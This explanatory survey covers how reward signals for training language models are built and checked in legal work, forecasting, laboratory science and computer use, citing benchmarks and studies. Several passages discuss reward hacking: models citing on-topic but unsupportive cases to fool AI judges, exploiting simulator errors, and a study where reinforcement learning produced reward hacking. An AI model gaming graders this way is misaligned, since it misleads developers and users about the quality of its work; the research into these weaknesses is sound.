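The same researchers tested harder checks by planting errors in excerpts from real briefs, adding some false case summaries written by language models, and letting AI agents search legal databases. The best agent, which used GPT-5, caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented rulings and 52.8% of wrong page references. But judging by its overall scores, only about four in ten of the citations it flagged were wrong. Some failures came from missing data, since page numbers are hard to get without a subscription to a commercial database.

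*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested only whether models could tell if a cited source supported a claim. Each model received a passage and the text of the case or page it cited. Verma replaced some citations with a different case, or kept the case and changed only the page. The table shows three of the fourteen model set-ups, tested on court opinions.

| Model | Wrong cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged by mistake |
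|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

As a verifier, GPT-5.4 would accept 40% of citations to a wrong page and reject 13% of correct ones. When the models accepted a wrong page, it was usually because the page discussed the same topic as the claim. Judges of medical replies made the same kind of mistake, and a model could exploit it by citing cases that are on topic but don't support the argument. When told to verify the cited page, the models caught more errors but also rejected more correct citations. The true error rates may be slightly lower, because legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time.

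An AI judge may also answer from memory instead of reading the source. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the strongest models saw only a case's citation and still picked its holding, the point of law that the court decided, about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. In the same study, requiring a second, much smaller kind of model to agree before accepting an answer halved the number of wrong citations and kept nearly all the correct answers.

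An AI judge can do worse with an incomplete database than with none. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges notice that a newer document has replaced the one a text cites. With a correct database of replacements, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted entries from the database, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, and they usually didn't mention any conflict. When warned that the database was incomplete, three of the four judges recovered most of the loss.

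### Past judgments as an answer key

Chinese criminal judgments are a convenient answer key because each one records the articles of law that the court applied, the charge and the sentence. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, used them to train models that predict a judgment from the facts of a case. For the articles, the reward is:

article reward = share of the model's articles that the court applied × share of the court's articles that the model named

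If the court applied two articles and the model names three, including both of the court's, it earns 2/3 × 2/2, or 0.67. The reward for the charge works in the same way. The sentence gets partial credit:

sentence reward = exp(−ξ × |predicted sentence − actual sentence| ÷ actual sentence)

The constant ξ sets how strict the formula is. If ξ is 1 and the court imposed 24 months, a prediction of 30 months scores e^(−0.25), or about 0.78.

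A correct prediction can rest on bad reasoning, so Kang and colleagues added rewards for including four steps (facts, articles, charge and sentence) and for consistency between them. One consistency score measures how usual the predicted sentence is for the charge, which pushes the model towards typical sentences. If past sentences for a charge average 12 months with a standard deviation of 4, a prediction of 20 months scores only about 0.14, even if the court imposed 20 months because the crime was unusually serious.

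Kang and colleagues describe these rewards as proxies. Three legal experts rated reasoning steps in 800 test cases, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.64 to 0.72. But the rewards don't measure whether the model explained why the facts satisfy the statute or why a similar charge doesn't apply, and a defence lawyer would spend most of the case on those two questions.

*LegalEvolver* (2026) applies a similar reward to an agent that can search legal sources. Its reinforcement learning used only 1,448 past cases, after supervised training on 19,111 example steps. Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Indian judgments with feedback from an AI judge in *ReGal*, but it did worse than models that had only learned from examples.

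In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for the right result also improves its reasoning. They rewarded one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, for correct outcomes. They rewarded another copy using a separate model that had learned to imitate rubric scores for the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning. An AI evaluator then scored both copies on Chinese civil cases about harm and compensation.

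| Training | Final judgment | Statutes | Issue in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 36.1 | 39.4 | 39.0 |
| Then outcome reward | 37.6 | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Then rubric-based reward | 38.5 | 39.6 | 37.3 |

The outcome reward improved the judgments, but the model got slightly worse at finding the relevant statutes and the issue in dispute. These differences are small. The two rewards differed more on a separate set of tasks about statutes, charges, sentences and calculations, where a rubric-based reward for content raised the average score from 60.6 to 66.7 and the outcome reward raised it only to 60.9. A confident misstatement of the law could still pass both rubric-based rewards, because "correctness" in the reasoning rubric means that each step plays a suitable role in the argument, and the AI judge that scored content had no reference answer.

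### Rubrics written by lawyers

PRBench applies HealthBench's method of grading with weighted criteria to law and finance. Its legal section has 500 tasks and 9,092 criteria, written by people with law degrees. Other experts reviewed the rubrics and accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. The best AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.60. In November 2025 the best model scored 0.37 out of 1 on the hardest legal tasks.

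Several successors have appeared, including *LexRubric* (2026), which contains 12,337 expert criteria for Chinese legal tasks. Legal Research Bench is stricter than PRBench and closer to what a client needs, because an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations are valid. It has 413 questions about US law, with an average of 9.4 criteria per question. Practising attorneys took about four hours to prepare each one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points but got only 42.9% of the answers fully right. Across all models, 4.3% of answers met every criterion but failed because of a bad citation.

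The gap between the two scores is a problem for training on such a rubric. Awarding points for each criterion rewards a memorandum that is mostly right, even if the missing part is the exception that decides the case. Rewarding only answers that meet every criterion avoids this but leaves fewer successes to learn from. The weakest model in the study got 12.6% of answers fully right. With eight attempts per question, a model at that level would fail every attempt on at least a third of the questions and learn nothing from those.

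The judge's mistakes also matter more than its overall accuracy suggests. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the judge. It agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of criteria and wrongly gave credit on 5.6%. But the attorneys had failed only 32.3% of the criteria, so the judge passed about one in six of those that should have failed.

A worse failure is giving points to an answer despite an error that makes it worthless. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an AI grader scored three AI-written answers to an exam in which candidates write a judgment. The grader had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the answers 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

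Rubrics may also miss much of what lawyers value. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers assess AI-written answers to 30 tasks from commercial practice. The researchers had varied the model's instructions to produce answers at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two answers directly, their choices put the levels in almost the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. When they used rubrics, the correlation was 0.150 and each assessment took more than twice as long. The researchers suggest that experienced lawyers recognise persuasive force and strategic judgement but can't list them in advance.

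Using direct comparison as a reward would still be risky, because a model could learn to write longer answers rather than more thorough ones. The better answers were usually longer, and follow-up comparisons suggested that about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for them was linked to length. Some of that preference may be justified, since careful legal work covers more exceptions.

These studies used neither PRBench nor Legal Research Bench as a training reward. Legal Research Bench leaves out strategy, client counselling and negotiation because its questions need objective answers, so a reward built from it would not cover the bottom row of the memorandum table.

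### Statutes written as code

Some legal rules are already close to programs. Catala, a programming language for law, follows the usual structure of a statute, which is a general rule with exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If none does, the general rule applies, provided its conditions hold. If two exceptions apply at once, the program reports a conflict, which may mean the statute is ambiguous. Catala helped uncover an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

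*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes using such programs for training. One of its examples is the German rule for deadlines. A period triggered by an event starts on the following day. A one-month period normally ends on the same date in the next month, or on the last day of that month if the date doesn't exist. A deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. If a letter arrives on 31 January 2026 and the recipient has one month to respond, the period would end on Saturday 28 February, so the deadline is Monday 2 March. A program can check any number of attempts at this calculation.

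In Heydari and Leowald's training task, a model translates a statute into code, which is one step removed from giving advice. A checker gives full marks if the code is well formed and passes a set of tests, partial marks if it is well formed but fails a test, and no marks otherwise. The tests come from legal commentaries and worked examples. Heydari and Leowald write that a model can't game this reward in the relevant sense, because the checker never certifies an invalid program. But a valid program can still encode the wrong rule and pass. For example, if no test covers a deadline that falls on a public holiday, a translation that omits the rule for public holidays can get full marks. They acknowledge that the formal version can differ from the law, and that nobody has yet compared their design with other systems.

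The larger gap in the proposed checker is that it can't judge whether vague terms have been applied correctly. US courts consider five factors, including whether an activity is economic, when they decide whether it affects trade between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The checker can confirm that an analysis covers all five in a valid order, but not that its answer on any of them is right. For the dismissed manager, it could confirm that the memorandum discusses how serious the misconduct was, but a model that always called the misconduct serious would pass.

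### Court rulings as the verifier

Courts decide legal disputes, so an obvious way to check a model's answer is to compare it with the court's ruling. Rewarding the model for a match would train it to predict rulings, which is useful to a client deciding whether to settle but is a different skill from giving good advice or arguing well. The facts in datasets of past judgments also usually come from the judgments themselves, so a judge has already decided which witnesses to believe. A lawyer advising a client before trial doesn't have those findings.

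Rulings also can't grade competing versions of a brief. Group-based training compares, say, 16 attempts at the same task, but the court read only the briefs that the parties filed, so nobody knows how it would have responded to any others. A ruling can still score 16 predictions of who wins, including predictions stated as probabilities.

The cases that reach a ruling are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that out of 100 dismissals, 50 are clearly lawful, 40 are clearly unlawful and 10 are doubtful. If everyone has good advice, the employees in the first group don't sue and the employers in the second group settle. The court hears only the 10 doubtful cases and might decide five each way. Judging by the rulings alone, dismissal cases would look unpredictable, although 90 of the 100 had a clear answer. In practice, some clear cases go to court because people are stubborn or badly advised,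 but the rulings will still include too few of them.

A reward that treats every past ruling as correct trains the model to reproduce past bias. For example, if San Francisco's strictest and most lenient asylum judges heard the same number of cases, a model that always predicted refusal from the first and approval from the second would be right 96% of the time without reading any applications. Removing the judges' names would not solve the problem, because the same prediction on similar claims would then earn opposite rewards depending on a judge the model could not identify. *The Judge Variable* (2025) challenges methods of predicting judgments that ignore who the judge is. Including the judge makes the predictions more accurate, but it also teaches the model each judge's prejudices.

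If courts have treated one group of claimants unfairly, a model trained to predict rulings is rewarded for predicting the same treatment in future. An adviser who relied on the model would tell members of that group not to sue, and fewer cases would then reach the courts that could correct the pattern. Outcomes can also change quickly. The share of US asylum decisions that favoured the applicant fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later, so a verifier built on the earlier rulings would have greatly overestimated applicants' chances.

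### The argument that law suits AI

Heydari and Leowald think that critics exaggerate how much of law is uncertain. Law consists largely of written rules and recorded decisions, and many everyday questions about deadlines, taxes and eligibility have one right answer. To show that these questions matter, Heydari and Leowald cite figures from an Oregon insurer of lawyers in which missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims and 34% of damages.

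They also argue that the uncertain part of the law shrinks over time, because each ruling settles a question for later cases. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and a court rules that a moped counts as one because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court classifying a fast motorized scooter must follow the same reasoning. On this view, a verifier could cover more of the law as precedents accumulate.

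Legal Research Bench gives this view some support. Claude Opus 4.8 got 42.9% of answers fully right when it could search the web and case law, but only 8.7% without tools, so access to the written record helps a great deal. Models also did better in heavily regulated areas. On average, they got 44.2% of answers fully right on health law and 14.9% on family law, though the areas may differ in other ways.

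But precedents can look more settled than they are. One of Heydari and Leowald's examples concerns whether a dredge, a floating machine for digging underwater, is legally a vessel. An appeals court treated the question as settled because an earlier case had decided that a similar platform was not a vessel. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision. A verifier built on the earlier case would have rejected the answer that turned out to be right.

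Lawyers also earn much of their money on questions where legal authorities conflict, and models are weaker there. Models fully correctly answered 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. The attorneys who wrote the benchmark expected other attorneys to agree on the answers, even in the first group.

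## Forecasting and laboratory science: events as the grader

Physicians and lawyers who write rubrics decide what a good answer looks like before anyone has acted on it. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, call this "human prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a model graded this way cannot discover strategies that its graders undervalue and that it inherits their mistakes. If people had trained a model on expert answers 1,000 years ago, it might have explained physical problems in theistic terms. People moved beyond such explanations by running experiments and observing the results.

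Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from measuring what happens after the model acts. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be the student's exam results. People can supply grounded signals too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

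Someone still has to choose the signal. A drug that slows the heart, for example, would improve the health assistant's reward without making the user fitter. Silver and Sutton propose letting a neural network choose and combine signals according to the user's goal, and adjusting that network when the user is dissatisfied. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The network would be a learned reward model, with errors that a policy could exploit, and the user's satisfaction is still a human judgement, though made after the event.

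*The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critical reply to the essay, and the discussion around it raise a concern about future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much more central role. In present systems, developers can probably train out flagrant lying and cheating, because feedback on these is as easy to get as feedback on a wrong answer in mathematics.

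In forecasting and some laboratory work, choosing the signal is fairly easy. A forecast can be scored by whether the event happened, and an experiment in protein production by the cost per gram.

### Why honest forecasts score best

The usual reward for a forecast is based on the Brier score:

cost = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Training uses the negative of the cost as the reward. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p, the expected cost is:

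q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if p equals q. If a forecaster's belief is 0.8, the average penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.8, 0.20 for reporting 1 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Other plausible rewards don't encourage honest probabilities. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event had an 80% chance would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1, and so would do better by exaggerating. The usual reward in mathematics, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignores confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained with this reward will become overconfident.

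### Training on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave its own probability. A second experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error measures how far forecasts are from the frequencies of events. It is zero if 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and the same holds for every other probability.

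| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat a much larger one but not the market. Still, simulated bets on all the questions made a profit after an allowance for fees, so its forecasts seemed to contain information that the prices lacked.

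Later experiments started from stronger models. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison, on a scale where forecasting 50% on every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, training added only three points.

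Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five strictly proper rewards by training the same model on 7,076 questions. The Brier reward lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. A forecaster who gave every test event a probability of 28.5%, the share that happened, would have scored 0.204. Three of the other four rewards did about as well as the Brier reward. The logarithmic reward gave the lowest calibration error, but Mantic found it less stable in training, perhaps because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

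The models in these experiments were given their evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search for evidence. They used only 1,028 events but had the model forecast most of them on several dates, which made 3,965 tasks. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so they added up the squared errors for all the outcomes, which makes the scores higher. Training lowered the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624, though the market's forecasts were still better. Training with one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

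Ye and colleagues then gave the articles that each version had found to other models. All of these models forecast better with the trained version's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into more accurate probabilities, and a smaller part came from better searching.

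*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a smaller open model. After training on about 2,100 questions, the model beat frontier models at about 5% of their running cost, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The advantage was concentrated in the more uncertain questions, those with market prices between 0.30 and 0.70.

### Using the past as the future

Waiting for events would make training very slow, so most researchers use events that have already happened, but too late to be in the model's training data. The model still has to predict them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, turned about 248,000 news articles into 745,000 candidate questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. After filtering, they kept 52,183.

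The main danger is that answers leak into the training material. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues had selected contained their own answers. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. After the researchers removed the leaks, training improved the model. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

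Answers can also leak through news sites that update old articles and search engines that rank pages with hindsight, so Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly archives and stopped a month before each answer was due. In the 2025 Polymarket experiment, the model saw each question only once, because a second pass taught it what had happened. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a question asks whether something will happen before December and the market settles it in June, the answer is almost certainly yes. The researchers therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends a stricter test on questions that were still open during training, since resolved ones may appear in a model's original training data.

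*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by training models on events that had not happened yet. Each evening, three small models forecast about 500 events due the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The following evening, a program looked up the outcomes, filled in the rewards and updated the models. About 36% of the outcomes were not available in time, so the researchers discarded those questions. After eight days, all three models were more accurate and better calibrated. However, the models could look up prediction markets, so part of the gain may come from learning to find the market price. Daily updates also limit this kind of training to events that resolve within a day.

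### The noise of a single outcome

A good forecast can score worse than a bad one on a single event. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and one attempt says 0.80 while another says 0.95. If the event happens, the overconfident forecast gets a smaller squared-error penalty, 0.0025 against 0.04, so training reinforces it over the accurate one four times out of five. The accurate forecast has a lower average penalty only because it does much better when the event doesn't happen, 0.64 against 0.9025. It would take about 110 such questions for its average lead to reach twice the standard error. Making more attempts at one question doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

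The standard GRPO formula turns this noise into a bias. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 0.8. If the event happens, slightly higher forecasts score a little better than the others. If it doesn't, slightly lower forecasts score better, by a margin about four times as large. Because the event happens four times as often as it doesn't, the upward and downward updates would cancel on average. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes both updates the same size. The upward updates are still four times as frequent, so the forecasts drift above 0.8.

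Ye and colleagues derived the probability that the formula favours when groups are large. Each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of the rewards for that outcome, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In this example:

favoured forecast = (0.8 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 1 + 0.2 ÷ 4) = 0.94

Once the forecasts reach 0.94, the same calculation gives 0.98, so the model drifts towards certainty. In the 2025 Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the standard formula, compared with 7.9% without the division. One forecast gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Leaving out the division made some answers switch between English and Chinese or contain gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both.

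Replacing the outcome with a market price can reduce the noise, because a price of 0.80 gives the model far more information than a single yes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) did this with 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, and its small models beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the price is a crowd's judgement made before the event, which is what Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid. A model trained to match it is penalised for disagreeing with the market, even when the model is right.

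Chandak and colleagues reduced the noise by asking questions whose answers were names. A model with bad reasoning can easily guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but it will seldom guess the name of a prime minister. They needed an AI judge to decide whether the model's answer matched the correct name, which is much easier than grading an argument.

The Brier reward gave too little for correct long shots on open questions. In the version used, a right answer given with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q², so a right answer given with 10% confidence earns only 0.19. The model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts, so it rarely discovered surprising answers. Adding 1 to the reward for every correct answer cut that share to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so for any given answer, the model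 still earns the most on average by stating its true confidence.

### Laboratories as graders

Testing a proposed chemical synthesis, Toner's example of a hard-to-check task, is slow and costly. A chemist must obtain the ingredients, run each reaction for hours, separate the product and identify it with instruments. If no product appears, the route may be impossible, or the solvent may have been damp. A failed experiment is therefore weaker evidence against a plan than a failed software test is against a program.

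Automation makes such trials cheaper. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5's task was to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein by cell-free synthesis, in which a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals produces the protein without living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, and a program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the reactions, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured the protein by its fluorescence.

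In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made protein for $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 received the results of each round as files and used them to design the next, but its weights stayed the same throughout. Smith and colleagues write that a laboratory working at this scale could produce enough data for reinforcement learning, which their experiment didn't include.

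It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's ideas. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when the model gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract. The $698 comes from that earlier paper's figures, so differences between the two laboratories may account for part of the gap. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people had to help with procedures and handling ingredients.

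Even a direct measurement can be a proxy. The robots screened mixtures in tiny wells, but the record was for larger tubes, which let in more oxygen. One mixture made 0.78 grams per litre in the wells and another only 0.29. In the tubes, the first made 2.77 and the second 3.04, a difference within the measurement error. A model trained only on the results from the wells would have learned to score the first mixture higher.

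In *LabApprentice* (2026), an agent writes programs for laboratory robots, and instrument readings show whether each operation worked. For example, a scale can show whether a robot dispensed the right amount of powder. The agent's weights stay fixed here too, but it stores what it learns, including tools it has written, for use in the next run. Instrument checks can confirm that the robots followed the procedure, but not that the procedure was a good idea.

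### Cheap substitutes for experiments

A simulator or a trained predictor can score thousands of designs in the time one experiment takes. Silver and Sutton suggest using a materials simulator to reward an agent that searches for stronger materials. But they observe that earlier systems, which mastered games through simulated practice, never extended to open-ended real-world problems.

Optimisation makes a simulator's errors matter more. Suppose the true strengths of candidate materials vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the simulator adds random errors of the same size. If a designer picks the best of 10 simulated candidates, its predicted strength will be about 2.2 units above average, and its true strength about 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. Half of the predicted gain is error in both cases, but the overestimate grows as the designer searches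 more candidates.

These errors are random, so a wider search still finds better materials. But if a simulator consistently overrates some unusual structure, a policy can exploit the error, as it can with an AI judge. Laboratory tests of the highest-scoring designs can reveal the error. The developer can then use the results to correct the simulator, so each experiment improves the scoring of many later attempts.

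A language model can also serve as the predictor. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained one to judge which of two research ideas would work better. Reinforcement learning alone led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers trained the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

The protein experiment included a small test of such predictions. In the first three rounds, a second language model, in the role of a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. Only the laboratory results gave reason to doubt these scores. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs also fell in two later rounds without any scoring. Smith and colleagues could not establish whether the scores had any value.

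### How the two kinds of trial compare

| | Forecasting | Protein experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | None for past events; a day or more for new ones | About 20 hours per reaction; about a month per round |
| Cost per trial | Running the model and searching the news | About three cents of ingredients, plus plates, robots and staff |
| Noise | High: each event gives a single outcome | Moderate: repeated reactions typically varied by 17% |
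| Can the trial be repeated? | No | Yes |

The laboratory's main advantage over forecasting is that experiments can be repeated. Smith and colleagues ran each mixture four times on a plate, and averaging four results halves the random variation, from 17% to about 8.5%. Forecasters can't rerun an election, so their luck averages out only over many different questions.

Researchers can grade any number of forecasts against one event, because a forecast seldom affects what it predicts. In a laboratory, every new mixture needs its own reaction. At the protein laboratory's pace, grading as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training would take more than 70 years. But grading a forecast tests only a prediction, not an action as a laboratory experiment does. A correct forecast that a company will fail, for example, doesn't show which decision would have saved it. Medical treatments and legal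 strategies are actions too, but nobody can repeat them from the same starting point.

Silver and Sutton expect slow physical trials to naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself, since even a drug designed by AI needs trials in people. Testing a model's forecasts against past events avoids the wait, but the supply of usable questions shrinks whenever developers train a new model on more recent text. The new model has already read about the events in that text, so Chandak and colleagues' method has to start again with later news.

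## Office work and computer use: checkable tasks that are hard to repeat

Ordering an item online is quick and needs no lab equipment, and the shop's records show immediately whether the order went through. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI models had nevertheless learned to use ordinary software more slowly than they learned to write it.

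Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, in a setting that responds the same way every time. This combines Karpathy's conditions that practice be resettable and efficient. A thousand agents can each work on a programming task in an identical copy of the code, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the site would detect and block them. Even if Amazon allowed them, the first orders would change the stock available to later agents.

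Patel also names two other causes. Models see much less good image and video material than text in their early training, and an hour of video is about a million tokens, the word fragments and other small units that models process. Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis had listed further obstacles a year earlier in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Agents run into the puzzles and scripts that websites use to keep bots out at unpredictable moments, and the virtual machines that agents work on have to keep running for hours.

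### Recent progress

AI systems have since improved quickly at computer use. On OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes, the best system reached 90.2% by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). A harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) from XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. When it appeared in June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

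The table shows how partial scores have risen since then. Its figures come from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The offline sets leave out tasks that need internet access.

| Model | OSWorld 2.0 | OSWorld 2.0, offline set | OSWorld 2.1, offline set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 65.7% | |
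| GPT-6 Astra | | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 89.3% |

Part of the rise from 54.8% to 89.3% comes from the change in test version, since GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher on the newer version. Scores that give partial credit also overstate how often an agent finishes the job. Even so, Patel's premise that progress is slow no longer holds on these tests.

The improvement doesn't show which of the proposed causes mattered most. Better visual perception may explain some of it, since GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. But *OSWorld 2.0* reported in June that agents seldom failed because they couldn't operate the screen. They forgot stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. An agent would have to practise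 long tasks to stop making these mistakes.

### How little one long attempt teaches

Patel's argument depends on models needing many attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a calculation to explain why they do in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so learning which one comes next in a text provides at most about 16 bits of information. A model that already predicts well gains less, about 3 bits by Ord's estimate. As a rough check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its 10¹³ tokens of training text, which also gives 3 bits per token.

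In trial-and-error training, a pass-or-fail grade arrives only at the end of an attempt. If the model passes with probability p, the grade provides this much information:

bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives the model, on average, 1 bit of information when it passes half the time and 0.08 bits when it passes once in a hundred tries. Reasoning problems in 2025 took more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so the model received less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a task that takes a person about an hour and a half needs a million tokens per attempt. That attempt yields at most 1 bit, while predicting a million tokens of text yields about 3 million bits.

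These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them because learning whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is of very little use. Partial credit raises the limit, so a task with 27 separately graded checkpoints could provide up to 27 bits, though still spread over a million tokens. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, which AI judges grade separately. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on these, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Grading subgoals also shows whether an agent failed because of a misplaced click or a pointless detour.

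The attempts must also start from the same state, because the training update compares them with one another. If one agent orders a lamp and the next finds it sold out, training will reinforce whatever the first agent happened to do. Giving each attempt its own identical copy of the environment removes this kind of luck.

Parallel copies also save time. GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per *OSWorld 2.0* task, so 64 attempts in a row would take nearly two days. The computing cost remains high. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480 for one task in one training run.

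### Copies of software and simulated workplaces

Developers have responded by building copies of common software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service. The copy and the actions the agent can take in it form an environment. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, and one copy can support hundreds of tasks. An agent in the Airbnb copy might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer. In the Excel copy, the grader compares the agent's pivot table with a reference solution.

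*OSWorld 2.0* is a benchmark, but it shows what a fuller simulated workplace contains. It has 31 self-hosted websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, alongside ordinary desktop programs. Every task begins with files, messages and account records that agree with one another, as a real employee's would. In one task, the agent files an expense claim through an outdated web portal. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and look up missing employee details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. A simulated user answers such questions from a fixed set of facts.

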